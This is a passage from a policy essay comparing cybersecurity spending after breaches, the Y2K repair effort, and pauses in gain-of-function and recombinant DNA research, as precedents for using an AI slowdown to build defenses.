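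Suppose a company faces a 20% chance of a breach that would cost it $10 million, for an expected loss of $2 million. If it spends z million dollars on security, the chance of a breach falls from v to S = v / (2z + 1). The best amount to spend is then $500,000, or 25% of the expected loss, which halves the chance of a breach to 10% and reduces the expected loss by $1 million. A second $500,000 would reduce it by only about $333,000 more. The 37% figure is therefore a ceiling, and treating it as a target will often lead to recommending too much.

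The ceiling also depends on the model's assumptions. Jan Willemson showed in 2006 that under somewhat different assumptions, the best amount to spend can be anywhere from 50% to 100% of the expected loss. For example, if a single $1.5 million repair would eliminate the whole $2 million risk, the company should buy it. Yuliy Baryshnikov later proved that the 37% rule holds for a broad class of cases. The two results are compatible because they rest on different assumptions about how spending reduces risk. The original model also implies that the most vulnerable systems may not be worth protecting, because making them safe would cost too much.

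L includes only what the company itself loses. If the same breach would cost customers, banks and suppliers another $30 million, the full loss is $40 million, and the best amount for everyone together is $1.5 million, which would lower the chance of a breach to 5%. The company will still stop at $500,000, because the next dollar mostly protects other people. Gordon and colleagues extended the model in 2015 to include such losses and found that they raise the best amount of spending by at most 37% of the expected harm to others. The company is acting rationally, so better information about its own risk would not persuade it to spend the other $1 million. It would spend the full $1.5 million if the law made it pay for the whole $40 million loss.

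Jensen and Paine argue that towns had been spending too little on cybersecurity even by their own standards, since a company that already knew its risk and spent accordingly would have no reason to change its budget after one successful attack. They reject the alternative explanation, that the attack taught the town something new about its risk, because bond investors did not react when the news came out. But a mayor may have known less than a bond analyst. Under either explanation, the town had not been taking the danger seriously when it made decisions.

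Companies may also wait because they are uncertain which attack is coming and prefer to keep the money until the danger is clearer. A breach makes it clear, but only after it has cost them money. In a separate 2015 paper described by Maréchal and colleagues, Gordon and his coauthors found that sharing information about attacks reduces this uncertainty and leads firms to invest sooner.

### How much of the loss reaches the company

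Customers who leave after a breach could force companies to take other people's losses into account. Every US state requires organizations to tell people when their data have been stolen, partly on this theory. In 2014 thieves stole 56 million payment card numbers from Home Depot, the largest US home improvement retailer. *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (Hydari, Liang and Telang, 2024) tested whether shoppers punished Home Depot for the breach.

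The data cover 20 weeks of debit card sales from 302 stores. All of them belonged to the breached company, so the study compared the 188 stores that had a Lowe's, the main competitor, within three miles with the 114 that did not. Angry customers could easily switch only in the first group. Sales and visits followed the same path in both groups after the news, so there is no sign that customers left for Lowe's. Visits to stores near a Lowe's are unlikely to have dropped by more than about 5% relative to the others, but the estimate for sales is much less precise. The comparison also would not detect a boycott that hit every store equally.

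Investors don't punish companies consistently either. *Prioritizing Investments in Cybersecurity* (Celeny, Maréchal and colleagues, 2024) examined the share prices of 119 North American companies around cyber incidents between 2012 and 2022. Prices fell by an average of 0.89%, but the fall was no longer statistically significant after adjusting for the way share prices move together and become more volatile around such events. The average loss was 1.3% for data breaches and 5.21% for healthcare companies. The paper also cites work by Sasha Romanosky on more than 12,000 incidents, in which the median cost to the company was about $170,000, roughly a typical firm's annual IT security budget. A few very expensive incidents raised the average to $6 million. For most companies, then, modest spending may be a sensible response to the losses they bear.

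Disclosure could still work through managers, who may fear embarrassment even if customers stay. *Can Shareholders Benefit from Consumer Protection Disclosure Mandates?* (Ashraf and Sunder, 2023) argues that the state laws reduced risk to shareholders by encouraging managers to take precautions. The study of local governments that Scherbina summarizes found that adopting such laws did not reduce the risk of later breaches. Both findings could be right, since listed companies have shareholders and boards watching them.

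### Lessons from other people's breaches

Using an AI slowdown to build defenses would require most organizations to prepare for attacks they had not yet suffered. The closest equivalent in the breach data is a company whose competitor has been hacked. *The Role of Peer Events in Corporate Governance* (Ashraf, 2022) found that after breaches at similar firms, companies that had not been breached reported fewer serious weaknesses in their internal controls, including their IT controls, and were more likely to have a cybersecurity expert among their top managers.

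Jensen and Paine found something similar in counties in Arizona, Florida, Georgia and Iowa. Each additional hack of a local company was associated with a rise of 0.085 percentage points in IT's share of the county budget, which averaged 1.2%. The county itself had lost nothing, so heightened awareness is the likely reason. The result was statistically significant in only one of three versions of the analysis, so it is suggestive at best.

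Some companies respond to a breach by saving money instead of improving security. *Cybersecurity breaches and cash holdings* reports that attacked firms increased their cash from 23% of assets to nearly 27%, and similar firms also held more cash after the attack. Cash helps a company survive a breach but doesn't help the customers whose data was lost. Healy and Malhotra found the same preference in disaster policy, where governments paid for relief far more readily than for preparedness.

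The famous breach of Target, another large retailer, in late 2013 gave Home Depot an unusually clear warning. Thieves had used a vendor's stolen login and malware that copied card numbers from store registers. In 2014, attackers used a vendor's login and a variant of the same malware against Home Depot, which apparently did not notice for months, until the journalist Brian Krebs reported the theft. Home Depot had only a few months to respond to the warning, too little time to replace the registers in about 2,000 stores, but the Target breach had not prompted it to watch closely for the same attack.

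### Target and Equifax

Target's breach exposed 40 million payment cards and the personal details of up to 70 million customers. A detection system that the company had recently bought for $1.6 million raised alarms about the malware, but Target's security staff did not act on them in time. In the five-link chain, Target had spent the money but had not gained the capacity to use what it bought.

Target's chief information officer and chief executive both left within six months. The company hired its first chief information security officer and set aside $100 million to speed up its adoption of payment cards with chips, which are harder to copy. Part of this was voluntary, but in 2011, two years before the breach, Visa had announced that from October 2015, stores without chip readers would generally have to pay for fraud that chips would have prevented. That rule moved losses from banks to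 the stores that could prevent them, which is the remedy the Gordon-Loeb model implies. Every large retailer had to respond, including those that had never been breached. In 2017 Target also agreed with 47 states and the District of Columbia to pay $18.5 million, maintain a security program and submit to an outside assessment.

In 2017, attackers stole data on about 147 million Americans from Equifax, a credit-reporting company. They exploited a flaw in widely used web software for which a patch had been available since March of that year. Most of the victims had never chosen to deal with Equifax, which collects data from lenders and sells it to lenders, so they could not take their business elsewhere.

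Courts and regulators therefore had to supply the pressure. In 2019 Equifax agreed to pay at least $575 million to settle federal and state cases. In a related settlement with consumers, it promised to spend at least $1 billion on security and related technology over five years. Equifax had already begun to rebuild much of its systems, so it would have spent some of this money anyway. The federal order also requires outside assessments of its security every two years for 20 years. This requirement stays in force even if people forget the breach, and Congress doesn't have to renew it each year. Few pandemic programs have had a guarantee that long.

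### Governments after five attacks

Governments have no competitor or card network to discipline them, and they make most of the rules for everyone else. For five attacks, the table compares the money that officials requested or pledged with what remained by early 2026.

| Attack | Money requested or pledged | Money provided | Main rule or measure | Position by early 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US personnel records, 2015 | $3.1 billion fund to replace old federal computers | $100 million in the fund's first year, 2018 | Stronger logins for federal staff | Fund's authority to start new projects lapsed in December 2025 |
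| WannaCry, 2017 | £150 million over three years for English healthcare | Spread across national monitoring, software and local upgrades | Annual security assessments | Assessments continue; a bill covering more suppliers before Parliament |
| SolarWinds, 2020 | $9 billion for the same federal computer fund, $690 million for the federal cyber agency | $1 billion and $650 million | Software suppliers must vouch for their security practices | Government-wide requirement withdrawn |
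| Colonial Pipeline, 2021 | No comparable single request | Companies pay to comply | Mandatory security measures for major pipelines | Temporary directives; permanent rule only proposed |
| Change Healthcare, 2024 | $1.3 billion to help hospitals | None of the requested program | Compulsory encryption and stronger logins | Only proposed |

In 2015 the Office of Personnel Management, which keeps records on federal employees, disclosed that hackers had taken data on about 22 million people, including files from security clearance investigations. American officials blamed China. The agency's inspector general had warned of weak security for years. Over the following weeks the White House ran a "cybersecurity sprint", which raised the share of civilian federal users logging in with an identity card as well as a password from 42% to 72%. The change cost little and happened quickly because many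 employees already had the cards.

Replacing old computers went more slowly, as the table shows. The government obligated about $421 million for identity protection services for the victims, several times what Congress first put into the computer fund. Congress extended those services through September 2026, so victims could still get help after the fund lost its authority to start new work.

In May 2017, the self-spreading ransomware WannaCry disrupted at least 80 of England's 236 National Health Service (NHS) trusts, forcing the NHS to cancel an estimated 19,000 appointments. Microsoft had released a patch two months earlier, and most of the infected NHS computers could have installed it. The government estimated the cost at £92 million, most of it for restoring IT systems. After the attack, it negotiated newer Windows software for the whole NHS and set up central monitoring.

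The NHS did not suffer another attack on the scale of WannaCry through its own old Windows machines, but in June 2024, ransomware at Synnovis, a supplier that runs blood tests for London hospitals, forced them to postpone more than 10,000 appointments. The rules prompted by WannaCry had applied mainly to the health service itself. In November 2025, more than eight years after WannaCry, the government introduced the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would extend regulation to critical suppliers.

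Russian intelligence officers hid malicious code in an update to network management software from SolarWinds, an American company whose customers included many government agencies. About 18,000 customers downloaded the update, and the officers used it to break into at least nine federal agencies and about 100 companies. Security researchers discovered the breach in December 2020. In May 2021, President Biden issued an executive order that told agencies to encrypt data, monitor their computers centrally and require multi-factor authentication, which means confirming a login with something besides a password. The order also used the government's buying power to press software suppliers to improve security, and later guidance required them to attest that they followed secure practices.

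Some of those technical changes are built into federal systems and would take effort to undo, but the institutions were easier to remove. The order had created a Cyber Safety Review Board to investigate major incidents, somewhat like the board that investigates plane crashes. The Trump administration dismissed its members in January 2025, while they were examining a Chinese campaign against telephone companies. A year later the White House budget office withdrew the requirement for supplier attestations, calling it burdensome and unproven, and left agencies to decide what to ask for. Industry had complained that the requirement produced paperwork instead of security, and Kwon and Johnson's results make that complaint plausible. The administration gave a reason for its decision, as it did with the mRNA contracts, so this was more a reversal than neglect.

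The executive order came five days after ransomware hit Colonial Pipeline, which carries nearly half of the fuel used on the East Coast. The company shut the pipeline for about six days, and drivers emptied filling stations across the Southeast. Pipelines had followed voluntary security guidelines, but within weeks the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) ordered major operators to report attacks, and in July it required specific protections. Operators complained that these requirements were too rigid, and TSA rewrote them in 2022 to set goals and let companies choose how to meet them. The requirements are temporary directives that TSA has to keep renewing, and it did not propose a permanent rule until November 2024.

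Congress passed a law in March 2022 requiring companies in critical industries to report serious attacks to the government within 72 hours. The requirement depends on a detailed rule, which officials first planned to finish in October 2025 and then postponed to May 2026. Four years after the vote, the requirement had still not taken effect. When an attack moves Congress to pass a law, carrying it out can take years of administrative work that gets much less attention.

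Colonial's attackers had entered through an old remote access account that lacked multi-factor authentication. In February 2024, criminals entered Change Healthcare, a UnitedHealth Group subsidiary that processes medical claims, through a remote access system that also lacked it. The company paid a $22 million ransom. Pharmacies couldn't process prescriptions and clinics went unpaid for weeks, and the criminals took data on about 190 million people. The attack cost UnitedHealth about $3 billion that year. Most of the industry had heard in the three years since Colonial that this safeguard mattered, yet one of the most important companies in American healthcare still hadn't applied it to every system.

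The Biden administration asked Congress for hospital security funding three weeks after the attack, but Congress did not provide it. In its final weeks the administration proposed requiring organizations that hold health records to use encryption and multi-factor authentication. It estimated that compliance would cost about $9 billion in the first year. Hospital groups objected that their members could not afford this, and small rural hospitals have a good case. New York, by contrast, combined new security rules for hospitals in 2024 with state money to help them comply.

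### CISA, state grants and the information-sharing law

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), created in 2018, helps protect civilian federal networks and advises companies, states and cities. Until 2025, increases in its regular budget appear to have lasted.

| Fiscal year | CISA regular budget ($ billion) |
|---|---|
| 2019 | 1.68 |
| 2020 | 2.02 |
| 2021 | 2.03, plus 0.65 in emergency money |
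| 2022 | 2.59 |
| 2023 | 2.91 |
| 2024 | 2.87 |

CISA's budget grew by about 71% in five years, while consumer prices rose by about 23%. Congress gave the agency emergency money after SolarWinds and raised its regular budget by almost as much the following year. Critics of emergency appropriations recommend this kind of regular increase. There was no long quiet period between the two funding decisions, and ransomware was in the news throughout those years.

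CISA's workforce, like CDC's, shrank much faster than its budget. For 2026 the Trump administration proposed cutting the agency's budget by about $495 million, while House appropriators proposed a cut of about $135 million. Before Congress had settled the budget, the agency's staff fell from about 3,400 to about 2,400 during 2025 through buyouts, early retirements and other departures.

Many Republicans regarded CISA's work on election misinformation as censorship, and the administration said it wanted the agency to return to its core mission. That could justify closing a few small programs, but it is a less convincing reason for the loss of nearly a third of the staff, most of whom worked on network defense. Jessica Ji and Andrew Lohn, analysts at Georgetown University, argue in CyberScoop (*Why blocking AI models won't stop the cyber threats they create*, 2026) that the cuts left a gap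 that AI companies are now trying to fill. They think these companies can help find flaws and write fixes but have too little incentive to protect the whole country.

In November 2021, Congress included $1 billion in cybersecurity grants for states and cities in a large infrastructure law. The grants totaled $200 million in 2022, $400 million in 2023, $300 million in 2024 and $100 million in 2025, while the share that states had to contribute rose each year, from 10% to 40%. This schedule was meant to move towns from federal money to their own regular budgets, and it gave them more warning than health departments had when they abruptly lost their COVID-19 grants. A town's ability to take over the cost depends on its tax revenue, and Jensen and Paine's finding about indebted towns is discouraging.

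The grant program and the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act both expired on September 30, 2025. The act, which Congress had passed six months after the personnel-records breach became public, protects companies from certain lawsuits when they share technical details of attacks with one another and the government. Few people in either party or in industry wanted it to end. But Rand Paul, the Republican chairman of the responsible Senate committee, objected to a simple renewal and wanted new limits on the involvement of the cybersecurity agency CISA with speech. The government was also about to shut down over an unrelated budget dispute.

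The grant program and the information-sharing law both lapsed for about six weeks. Congress revived them in November until January 30, 2026, and in February extended them through September 30, 2026. The extension allows the grant program to continue but does not by itself supply new money. Each short renewal of the information-sharing law leaves company lawyers unsure whether data they share the next month will still be legally protected. The federal government also stopped funding the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, which passed warnings to state and local governments, at the end of September 2025 and did not resume. The center began charging for membership.

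### Why cyber defense may hold up better than pandemic defense

Cyberattacks never stop, while a virus can disappear for ten years. A company that stops maintaining its defenses may be breached within months, and security staff get constant practice, much as Taiwan's epidemic command did from smaller outbreaks. Cyber defense therefore depends less than pandemic preparedness on people remembering the last disaster. Cyber defenses also become outdated faster, because new software brings new flaws and AI models such as Claude Mythos have begun to find them more quickly. A security team can fall behind even if its budget keeps up with inflation.

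Daily attacks best prepare organizations for similar attacks. A ransomware attack on one town does not show whether a country could cope with hundreds of hospitals and utilities failing in the same week. The closest precedent for failure on that scale is NotPetya, a destructive program that spread from Ukraine in June 2017. Research cited by Jensen and Paine found that it directly hit eight very large listed companies and, through them, disrupted 233 customers and 320 suppliers. Such events are rare enough for managers to forget, and most of the cost falls on others, so funding for protection against them has the same weaknesses as funding for mask stockpiles.

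Insurers could help keep companies investing in security between breaches. After heavy ransomware losses around 2020, many insurers began to require multi-factor authentication and reliable backups before they would sell or renew a policy. Because policies renew annually, companies face these requirements even in years without a breach. But insurance also reduces a company's losses from a breach, which can weaken its incentive to prevent one. Using security ratings for listed companies, Oyima-Antseleve (2023) found that managers were buying cyber insurance as a substitute for stronger defenses. Insurers' requirements would have to offset this effect, and insurers competing for customers may relax them.

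Rules that require spending every year seem more dependable. The card networks' fraud rule and Equifax's 20-year order stay in force without renewal, while officials or legislators must keep renewing the pipeline directives and the information-sharing law. Such lasting rules can still go out of date, and they do little for organizations that cannot afford to follow them.

During an AI slowdown, ransomware gangs would keep attacking with the tools they already have. The attacks would give banks and large companies a reason to keep improving their defenses, which health ministries lack between pandemics. Rural hospitals and small water utilities would face the same attacks with far less money. Ji and Lohn point out that such operators often run fragile systems around the clock with too few staff, so the hard part is installing a fix without causing a failure. More time could help if someone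 paid technicians to do the work.

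## Preparation without a disaster first: the year 2000 problem and pauses in biological research

In the late 1990s, companies and governments paid technicians to fix the year 2000 problem, or Y2K, in their computers. They did this on a far larger scale than after any breach, and they did most of the work before anything had gone seriously wrong. Memory cost around $1 per byte in the early 1960s, so programmers saved space by writing years with two digits, according to the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem*. A program that read "00" as 1900 might treat a loan due in 2000 as a century overdue or refuse to pay a pension. Programmers kept using two digits after memory became cheap. By the 1990s the problem could affect any payroll system, telephone exchange or power plant, and each owner had to search for it.

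### What the repairs cost and who paid

Estimates of worldwide spending run from $200 billion to $600 billion.

| Who made the estimate | Coverage | Amount ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Gartner, early forecast | World | 300–600 |
| A *Newsweek* journalist | World | 500 |
| IDC | World | 297, later 320 |
| John Koskinen, White House | World | 200 |
| Gartner | United States | 150–225 |
| IDC | United States | 134 |
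| Commerce Department | United States | 100 |

Gartner and IDC were rival firms that sold research on the computer industry. Gartner's early forecast and IDC's first figure come from Tech Monitor. Koskinen's total comes from Nextgov's *World spent $200 billion on Y2K fixes, U.S. says* (2000). The other figures are in *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem.

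All of these figures are unreliable. The Senate committee noted that there was no agreed method and that many organizations assumed a cost of one dollar per line of code. A company that replaced an old computer in 1998 might count the whole price as a Y2K cost, even if it would have bought a new one in 2001 anyway. The highest figure met with disbelief from the start. Washington Technology's *Is the Price Right?* (1996) pointed out that $600 billion was almost a tenth of America's national product.

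Most of the money came from the businesses that owned the computers. The Commerce Department estimated total spending at $100 billion for 1995 to 2001, of which the federal government had spent about $8 billion by late 1999, according to Government Executive's *Y2K costs government, businesses $100 billion* (1999). Forty-three states were together spending more than $3.3 billion, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *States Spending More Than $3 Billion on Y2K Problem* (1999). IDC found that companies mostly kept their computing budgets level and postponed other projects, according to Enterprise Systems Journal's *Sooner or Later, It Adds up to Real Money* (1998). Costs still grew as companies looked more closely, and AT&T raised its estimate from $300 million to $900 million.

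In October 1998, more than a year before January 1, 2000, Congress added $3.35 billion in emergency Y2K money, equal to about 40% of federal Y2K spending. Congress approved emergency money for Ebola and COVID-19 only after people had started dying.

### What forced the work

The year 2000 problem had a deadline that nobody could postpone, whereas officials can put off a cybersecurity rule for years. A bank that had not repaired its software by January 1, 2000 would face any failures that resulted. It would also suffer most of the damage itself, unlike a company whose breach mainly harms its customers.

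A deadline alone was not enough, because managers could still leave the problem to their computer departments. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American stock markets, told public companies that its anti-fraud rules applied to what they disclosed about Y2K. It also took action against brokers who failed to report their readiness. Chief executives therefore had to find out how ready their companies were. The Senate committee wrote hundreds of letters to companies and agencies, partly to get top managers involved, which it considered crucial.

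Fear of lawsuits led companies to make repairs, but it also made them reluctant to share information. If a company told customers that its product was safe and the product then failed, the customers could use that statement against the company in court. A law enacted in October 1998 limited the liability of companies that shared Y2K information in good faith. A second law, in July 1999, gave companies up to 90 days to respond to a complaint and fix the fault before a customer could sue.

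People outside the federal agencies checked the agencies' repairs. As early as 1996, Congress directed the White House budget office to estimate the cost of repairs and produce a strategy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Year 2000 Problem*. Representative Stephen Horn later published quarterly report cards on the agencies. A presidential council under Koskinen organized more than 20 working groups, each pairing a federal agency with the trade associations in its field. Industries also checked one another, with banks studying whether telephone companies were ready and telephone companies studying electricity suppliers.

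Many countries started very late. About 120 sent delegates to the first United Nations meeting on Y2K in December 1998, and Koskinen said probably half of them weren't sure why they were there. More than 170 countries attended the second meeting six months later, and nearly all of them had begun a serious national effort by then. The Senate committee thought outsiders had underestimated how much repair work took place in the last two months of 1999.

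### Whether the repairs were necessary

Hundreds of failures occurred at the new year, and technicians fixed most of them quickly. Some Medicare payments arrived late, an American spy satellite system lost part of its capability, and the Hong Kong Futures Exchange had an outage. There were probably more failures than governments admitted. Thirty-two countries officially reported none, although reliable news services had found many incidents there.

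The Senate committee concluded that the spending had been necessary, but it was not a neutral judge, because it had spent almost two years urging people to make these repairs. The Australian economist John Quiggin argued in *The Y2K scare* (2005) that most of the spending was "unproductive or, at least, misdirected". In a later blog post, *An echo of Y2K* (2009), he pointed out that many organizations had begun their fiscal year 2000 in April or July 1999, well before they finished their repairs. If the fault was as dangerous as people feared, their accounting systems should have failed then.

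That is a good test of accounting software, but a weaker one of a telephone exchange or a factory, where computers keep the ordinary calendar. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *The Economics of Y2K and the Impact on the United States* (1999) reported that many firms had run into date errors by November 1999 and had dealt with most of them quickly. So the fault was real, but an organization could often have waited for a program to fail and then repaired it.

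The other main evidence that Y2K spending was excessive comes from countries that spent little. IDC estimated that exaggeration had cost the world $70 billion. Basil Logan, who chaired New Zealand's Y2K commission, told Barton of the New Zealand Herald that the reasoning was flawed because IDC had looked at countries such as Russia, Bulgaria and Vietnam, which depended much less on technology. His objection is convincing for Vietnam but less so for Italy or Spain, which also spent less per person than the United States.

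The Senate committee gave other explanations for the late starters' success. Late starters could use diagnostic tools and experience that the early starters had paid for, and multinational companies repaired their own local operations. Some organizations set their computers' clocks back or kept extra staff ready to run things by hand. If these explanations are right, the low spenders were better protected than their spending would suggest, and the high spenders could have bought the same protection for less.

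Some of the effort clearly went to the wrong places. In late 1998 experts expected 2% to 3% of the chips built into machinery to fail. Tests a year later suggested the rate was 0.001%, or one failure in a factory with 100,000 chips instead of 2,000 to 3,000. But nobody knew that until engineers had tested a great many chips.

IDC's $70 billion is about 22% of its own estimate of total spending, so even this critic implied that most of the money was well spent, whereas Quiggin thought most of it was not. In *Y2K*, a look back after 25 years, Quiggin complained that almost no serious peer-reviewed research had compared the costs and benefits. He also cited an American report that concluded small businesses were right to wait and fix whatever failed. The repairs at large banks and government payment systems probably prevented serious disruption, while much of the checking of chips and small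 firms' computers was unnecessary. Without a proper study, no one can say how much of the total was spent on each.

The worst that critics say about the year 2000 work is that computer owners did too much. Even if that is right, the episode is encouraging in one respect for the argument about slowing AI, because owners all over the world carried out a huge program of protection before any disaster.

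### What was left afterward

Most repaired programs needed little further attention, so the usual problem of paying for upkeep did not arise with Y2K. Some organizations had listed their computers for the first time, and the US Postal Service had completely rebuilt its systems. Others took shortcuts. A common one, windowing, kept two-digit years and made the program read, for example, 00 to 29 as the 2000s and everything else as the 1900s. Such a program will fail again when dates pass the end of its window.

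The organizations that had coordinated the work closed almost at once. The Senate committee disbanded on February 29, 2000, and the International Y2K Cooperation Center was due to close the next day. The committee's final report named hacking and other threats to critical infrastructure as the next big challenge and suggested using the Y2K partnerships to counter them. But hacking had no deadline, and after the Office of Personnel Management lost files to hackers in 2015, the White House again had to ask Congress for money to replace old federal computers.

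### Recombinant DNA, 1974 to 1976

Nobody chose the Y2K deadline. In biology, scientists and governments have several times deliberately paused research to gain time, which is closer to what supporters of an AI slowdown propose.

The first pause concerned recombinant DNA, which scientists make by joining genetic material from different organisms. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking researchers everywhere to put off certain experiments, such as giving bacteria new kinds of resistance to antibiotics, until they understood the hazards better. Berg's group also asked NIH to set up an advisory committee and write guidelines, and called for an international meeting early the next year.

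Researchers appear to have respected the pause. In February 1975 about 140 people, mostly scientists, met at the Asilomar conference center in California. They agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions matched to the risk, and that the most dangerous experiments should wait. By then the general pause had lasted about seven months. NIH issued detailed guidelines in June 1976, nearly two years after the letter.

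The guidelines set levels of laboratory containment and, for some experiments, required bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. No such strain existed at the time of Asilomar, so a team in Alabama developed one, which NIH approved in 1976. This is a rare case of people building a physical safeguard because of a pause. They had a strong incentive, since colleagues could not start those experiments without it.

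The guidelines were still in force in August 2026, when NIH published a draft to replace them. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) describes them as the foundation of much of today's biosafety system. The draft would extend the rules to all biohazards, including natural disease-causing microbes. It would keep the institutional biosafety committees through which each university reviews its own experiments, but would change how institutions register with the agency and report accidents, according to a comparison by NIH (2026).

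Few preparedness measures have lasted that long. Any institution that wanted NIH money had to follow the guidelines, so compliance did not depend on anyone remembering the original fear. NIH also made the guidelines easier to follow by relaxing them from 1978 onward, as scientists gained experience and the feared accidents did not happen.

Senator Edward Kennedy complained that the scientists had been making public policy in private. They had invited few outsiders and kept the discussion mainly to laboratory accidents, leaving out biological weapons and the ethics of altering genes. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, was unwilling to rely on NIH's guidelines and stopped the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT for several months while a citizens' panel studied them. Other critics thought the danger had been imaginary. James Watson later regretted signing the 1974 letter. NIH's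 guidelines did not bind companies that took no federal money.

### Bird flu experiments, 2012 to 2013

In late 2011 two laboratories, one in the Netherlands and one in Wisconsin, were preparing to publish research on H5N1 bird flu. They had altered the virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, recommended that the journals leave out some details. On January 20, 2012, 39 flu researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause in this kind of research, so that they could explain its benefits and precautions and governments could review their policies. The pause lasted just over a year.

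The advisory board met again early in 2012. A foreign government considered one of the drafts so sensitive that officials could not send it by mail or email, according to Undark's *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work* (2024). The board no longer had the option of publishing the papers with details removed, and it voted to publish both in full. Michael Imperiale, a virologist on the board, found the public health case for sharing the results compelling, but he remembered wondering in the airport afterward what would happen if he was wrong.

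In March 2012 the US government told its agencies to review research on 15 dangerous microbes and toxins for possible misuse. WHO published laboratory safety advice that summer, and in early 2013 HHS introduced a special review of proposals to fund experiments like those on H5N1. The government extended the misuse policy to universities in 2014, and the policy remained part of federal oversight for more than a decade.

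The flu researchers who had declared the pause also decided when it had achieved its purpose, though they asked colleagues in countries without new rules, including the United States, to keep waiting. The pause did little to resolve doubts about the research itself. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist then at Harvard, argued that flu evolves so quickly that laboratory findings about one strain may not apply to another. If so, the work risked causing a pandemic in return for uncertain benefits. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who led the Wisconsin team, replied that the research had already shown that countries should stockpile bird flu vaccine. The pause gave both sides time to make their case, but no one was responsible for weighing the risks against the benefits.

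### The gain-of-function funding pause, 2014 to 2017

That job came with the next pause, which followed a series of accidents at American government laboratories in the summer of 2014. Dozens of CDC workers may have been exposed to live anthrax. Six vials of smallpox virus turned up in an unsecured NIH storage room, and the CDC shipped a dangerous flu virus by mistake. No one fell ill, but the accidents got a lot of attention just as Lipsitch and others were campaigning for a formal assessment of risky experiments.

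On October 17 the Obama administration stopped new funding for gain-of-function studies of influenza, SARS and MERS. Gain-of-function research gives a microbe new or stronger abilities. Most of it is harmless, and the dispute is about the small part that could make a microbe deadlier or help it spread. The administration said it would wait for advice from the biosecurity board and the National Research Council before deciding on a new policy. Nature reported that the two groups expected to finish within a year.

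They took longer. NIH paid a consulting firm, Gryphon Scientific, about $1.1 million for a roughly 1,000-page assessment of risks and benefits. The board made its recommendations in May 2016, and the White House issued guidance in January 2017. HHS turned that guidance into a review process in December 2017, when NIH lifted the pause after 38 months.

Under the new process, a committee at HHS reviewed proposals likely to produce a more dangerous pandemic pathogen, then gave the funding agency nonbinding advice. It had reviewed three proposals by January 2023, according to The Hill's *HHS policy for monitoring gain-of-function virus research unclear, GAO says*. The low count may reflect the small size of the field, since Imperiale estimates that only about a dozen laboratories in the world do such work. But agencies could also easily have missed some proposals, because the policy applied to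 research that scientists "reasonably anticipated" would create such a pathogen, and HHS had never set a standard for judging this. GAO recommended that HHS write one, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Improved Oversight of Pathogen Research*.

The microbiologist Arturo Casadevall, who had joined the call for a risk assessment, described the pause in Scientific American as "a knee-jerk reaction". The pause stopped some low-risk work, including Andrew Pekosz's research on ordinary seasonal flu at Johns Hopkins. NIH stopped 21 projects but allowed 10 of them to resume before the pause ended. Reviews could also be very slow. One scientist told Undark about applying in February 2022 to study mutations in a weakened coronavirus. The committee rejected the proposal in July 2024, partly because the results might no longer be useful after so long.

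### American policy from 2024 to 2026

COVID-19 and the suspicion that it had come from a laboratory in Wuhan gave officials a reason to try again. In May 2024 the Biden administration announced broader rules for risky research, though Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) noted that they were narrower than an earlier proposal. Zimmer and Mueller (2024) reported that Lipsitch gave the new rules an A minus but regretted that the government would tell the public little about the projects it reviewed.

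Those rules never took effect. Universities had prepared to follow them from May 6, 2025, but on May 5 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace them within 120 days (Congressional Research Service, *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*). He also ordered a halt to federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in the meantime, and NIH suspended projects that June. The deadline passed in September without a new policy. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had reviewed drafts for NIH and wanted strict limits, told *Reason* (2025) that nothing practical justified the delay.

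The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* is dated July 20, 2026, 441 days after the order. The earlier rules had mostly required extra review, but this policy forbids federal funding for seven kinds of experiment, including making a microbe spread more easily or bringing back an extinct one, if they could seriously harm society. A single independent board must review anything that might fall into these categories. An institution that breaks the rules can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years. The ban does not cover privately funded research, and extending it to that research would require a new law.

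The policy keeps existing suspensions in place until agencies have issued guidance and the review board exists. The board was due by October 18 and the guidance for universities by November 17. The law firm Jones Day (2026) summarized the policy in a newsletter dated November 17 and mentioned neither the board nor the guidance. In September, 40 projects that NIH had stopped in 2025 were still on hold, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese account of the dispute. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and doctors can treat it, so it is an unlikely cause of the next pandemic.

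Supporters of the ban had waited for it since the H5N1 papers. Wain-Hobson, in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, welcomed the end of federal support for experiments like those. Lipsitch also wants strict controls, but he thought officials could apply this wording in ways that were "too permissive" or "too restrictive", according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reported that Allen Segal of the American Society for Microbiology wanted the government to invest in safer facilities and training instead. The policy directs institutions to set up committees, training and safeguards but provides no money for them.

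Secrecy has persisted under every version of the rules so far. GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026) found that HHS still did not consistently disclose how it weighed risks and benefits, or how many projects involved dangerous pathogens. GAO had asked for more openness three years earlier.

### When deadlines and pauses produced work

All of these efforts eventually produced written rules, but most took much longer than planned.

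| Effort | Expected time | Actual time | Who had to finish the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA pause, 1974 | Until a meeting in early 1975 | 7 months, with full guidelines after 23 | Conference organizers, then NIH |
| H5N1 pause, 2012 | 60 days | 12 months | Governments, with no single one in charge |
| Gain-of-function funding pause, 2014 | About a year for expert advice | 38 months | Two advisory groups, the White House and HHS |
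| Replacement policy, 2025 | 120 days | 441 days, with research still suspended | White House science office |

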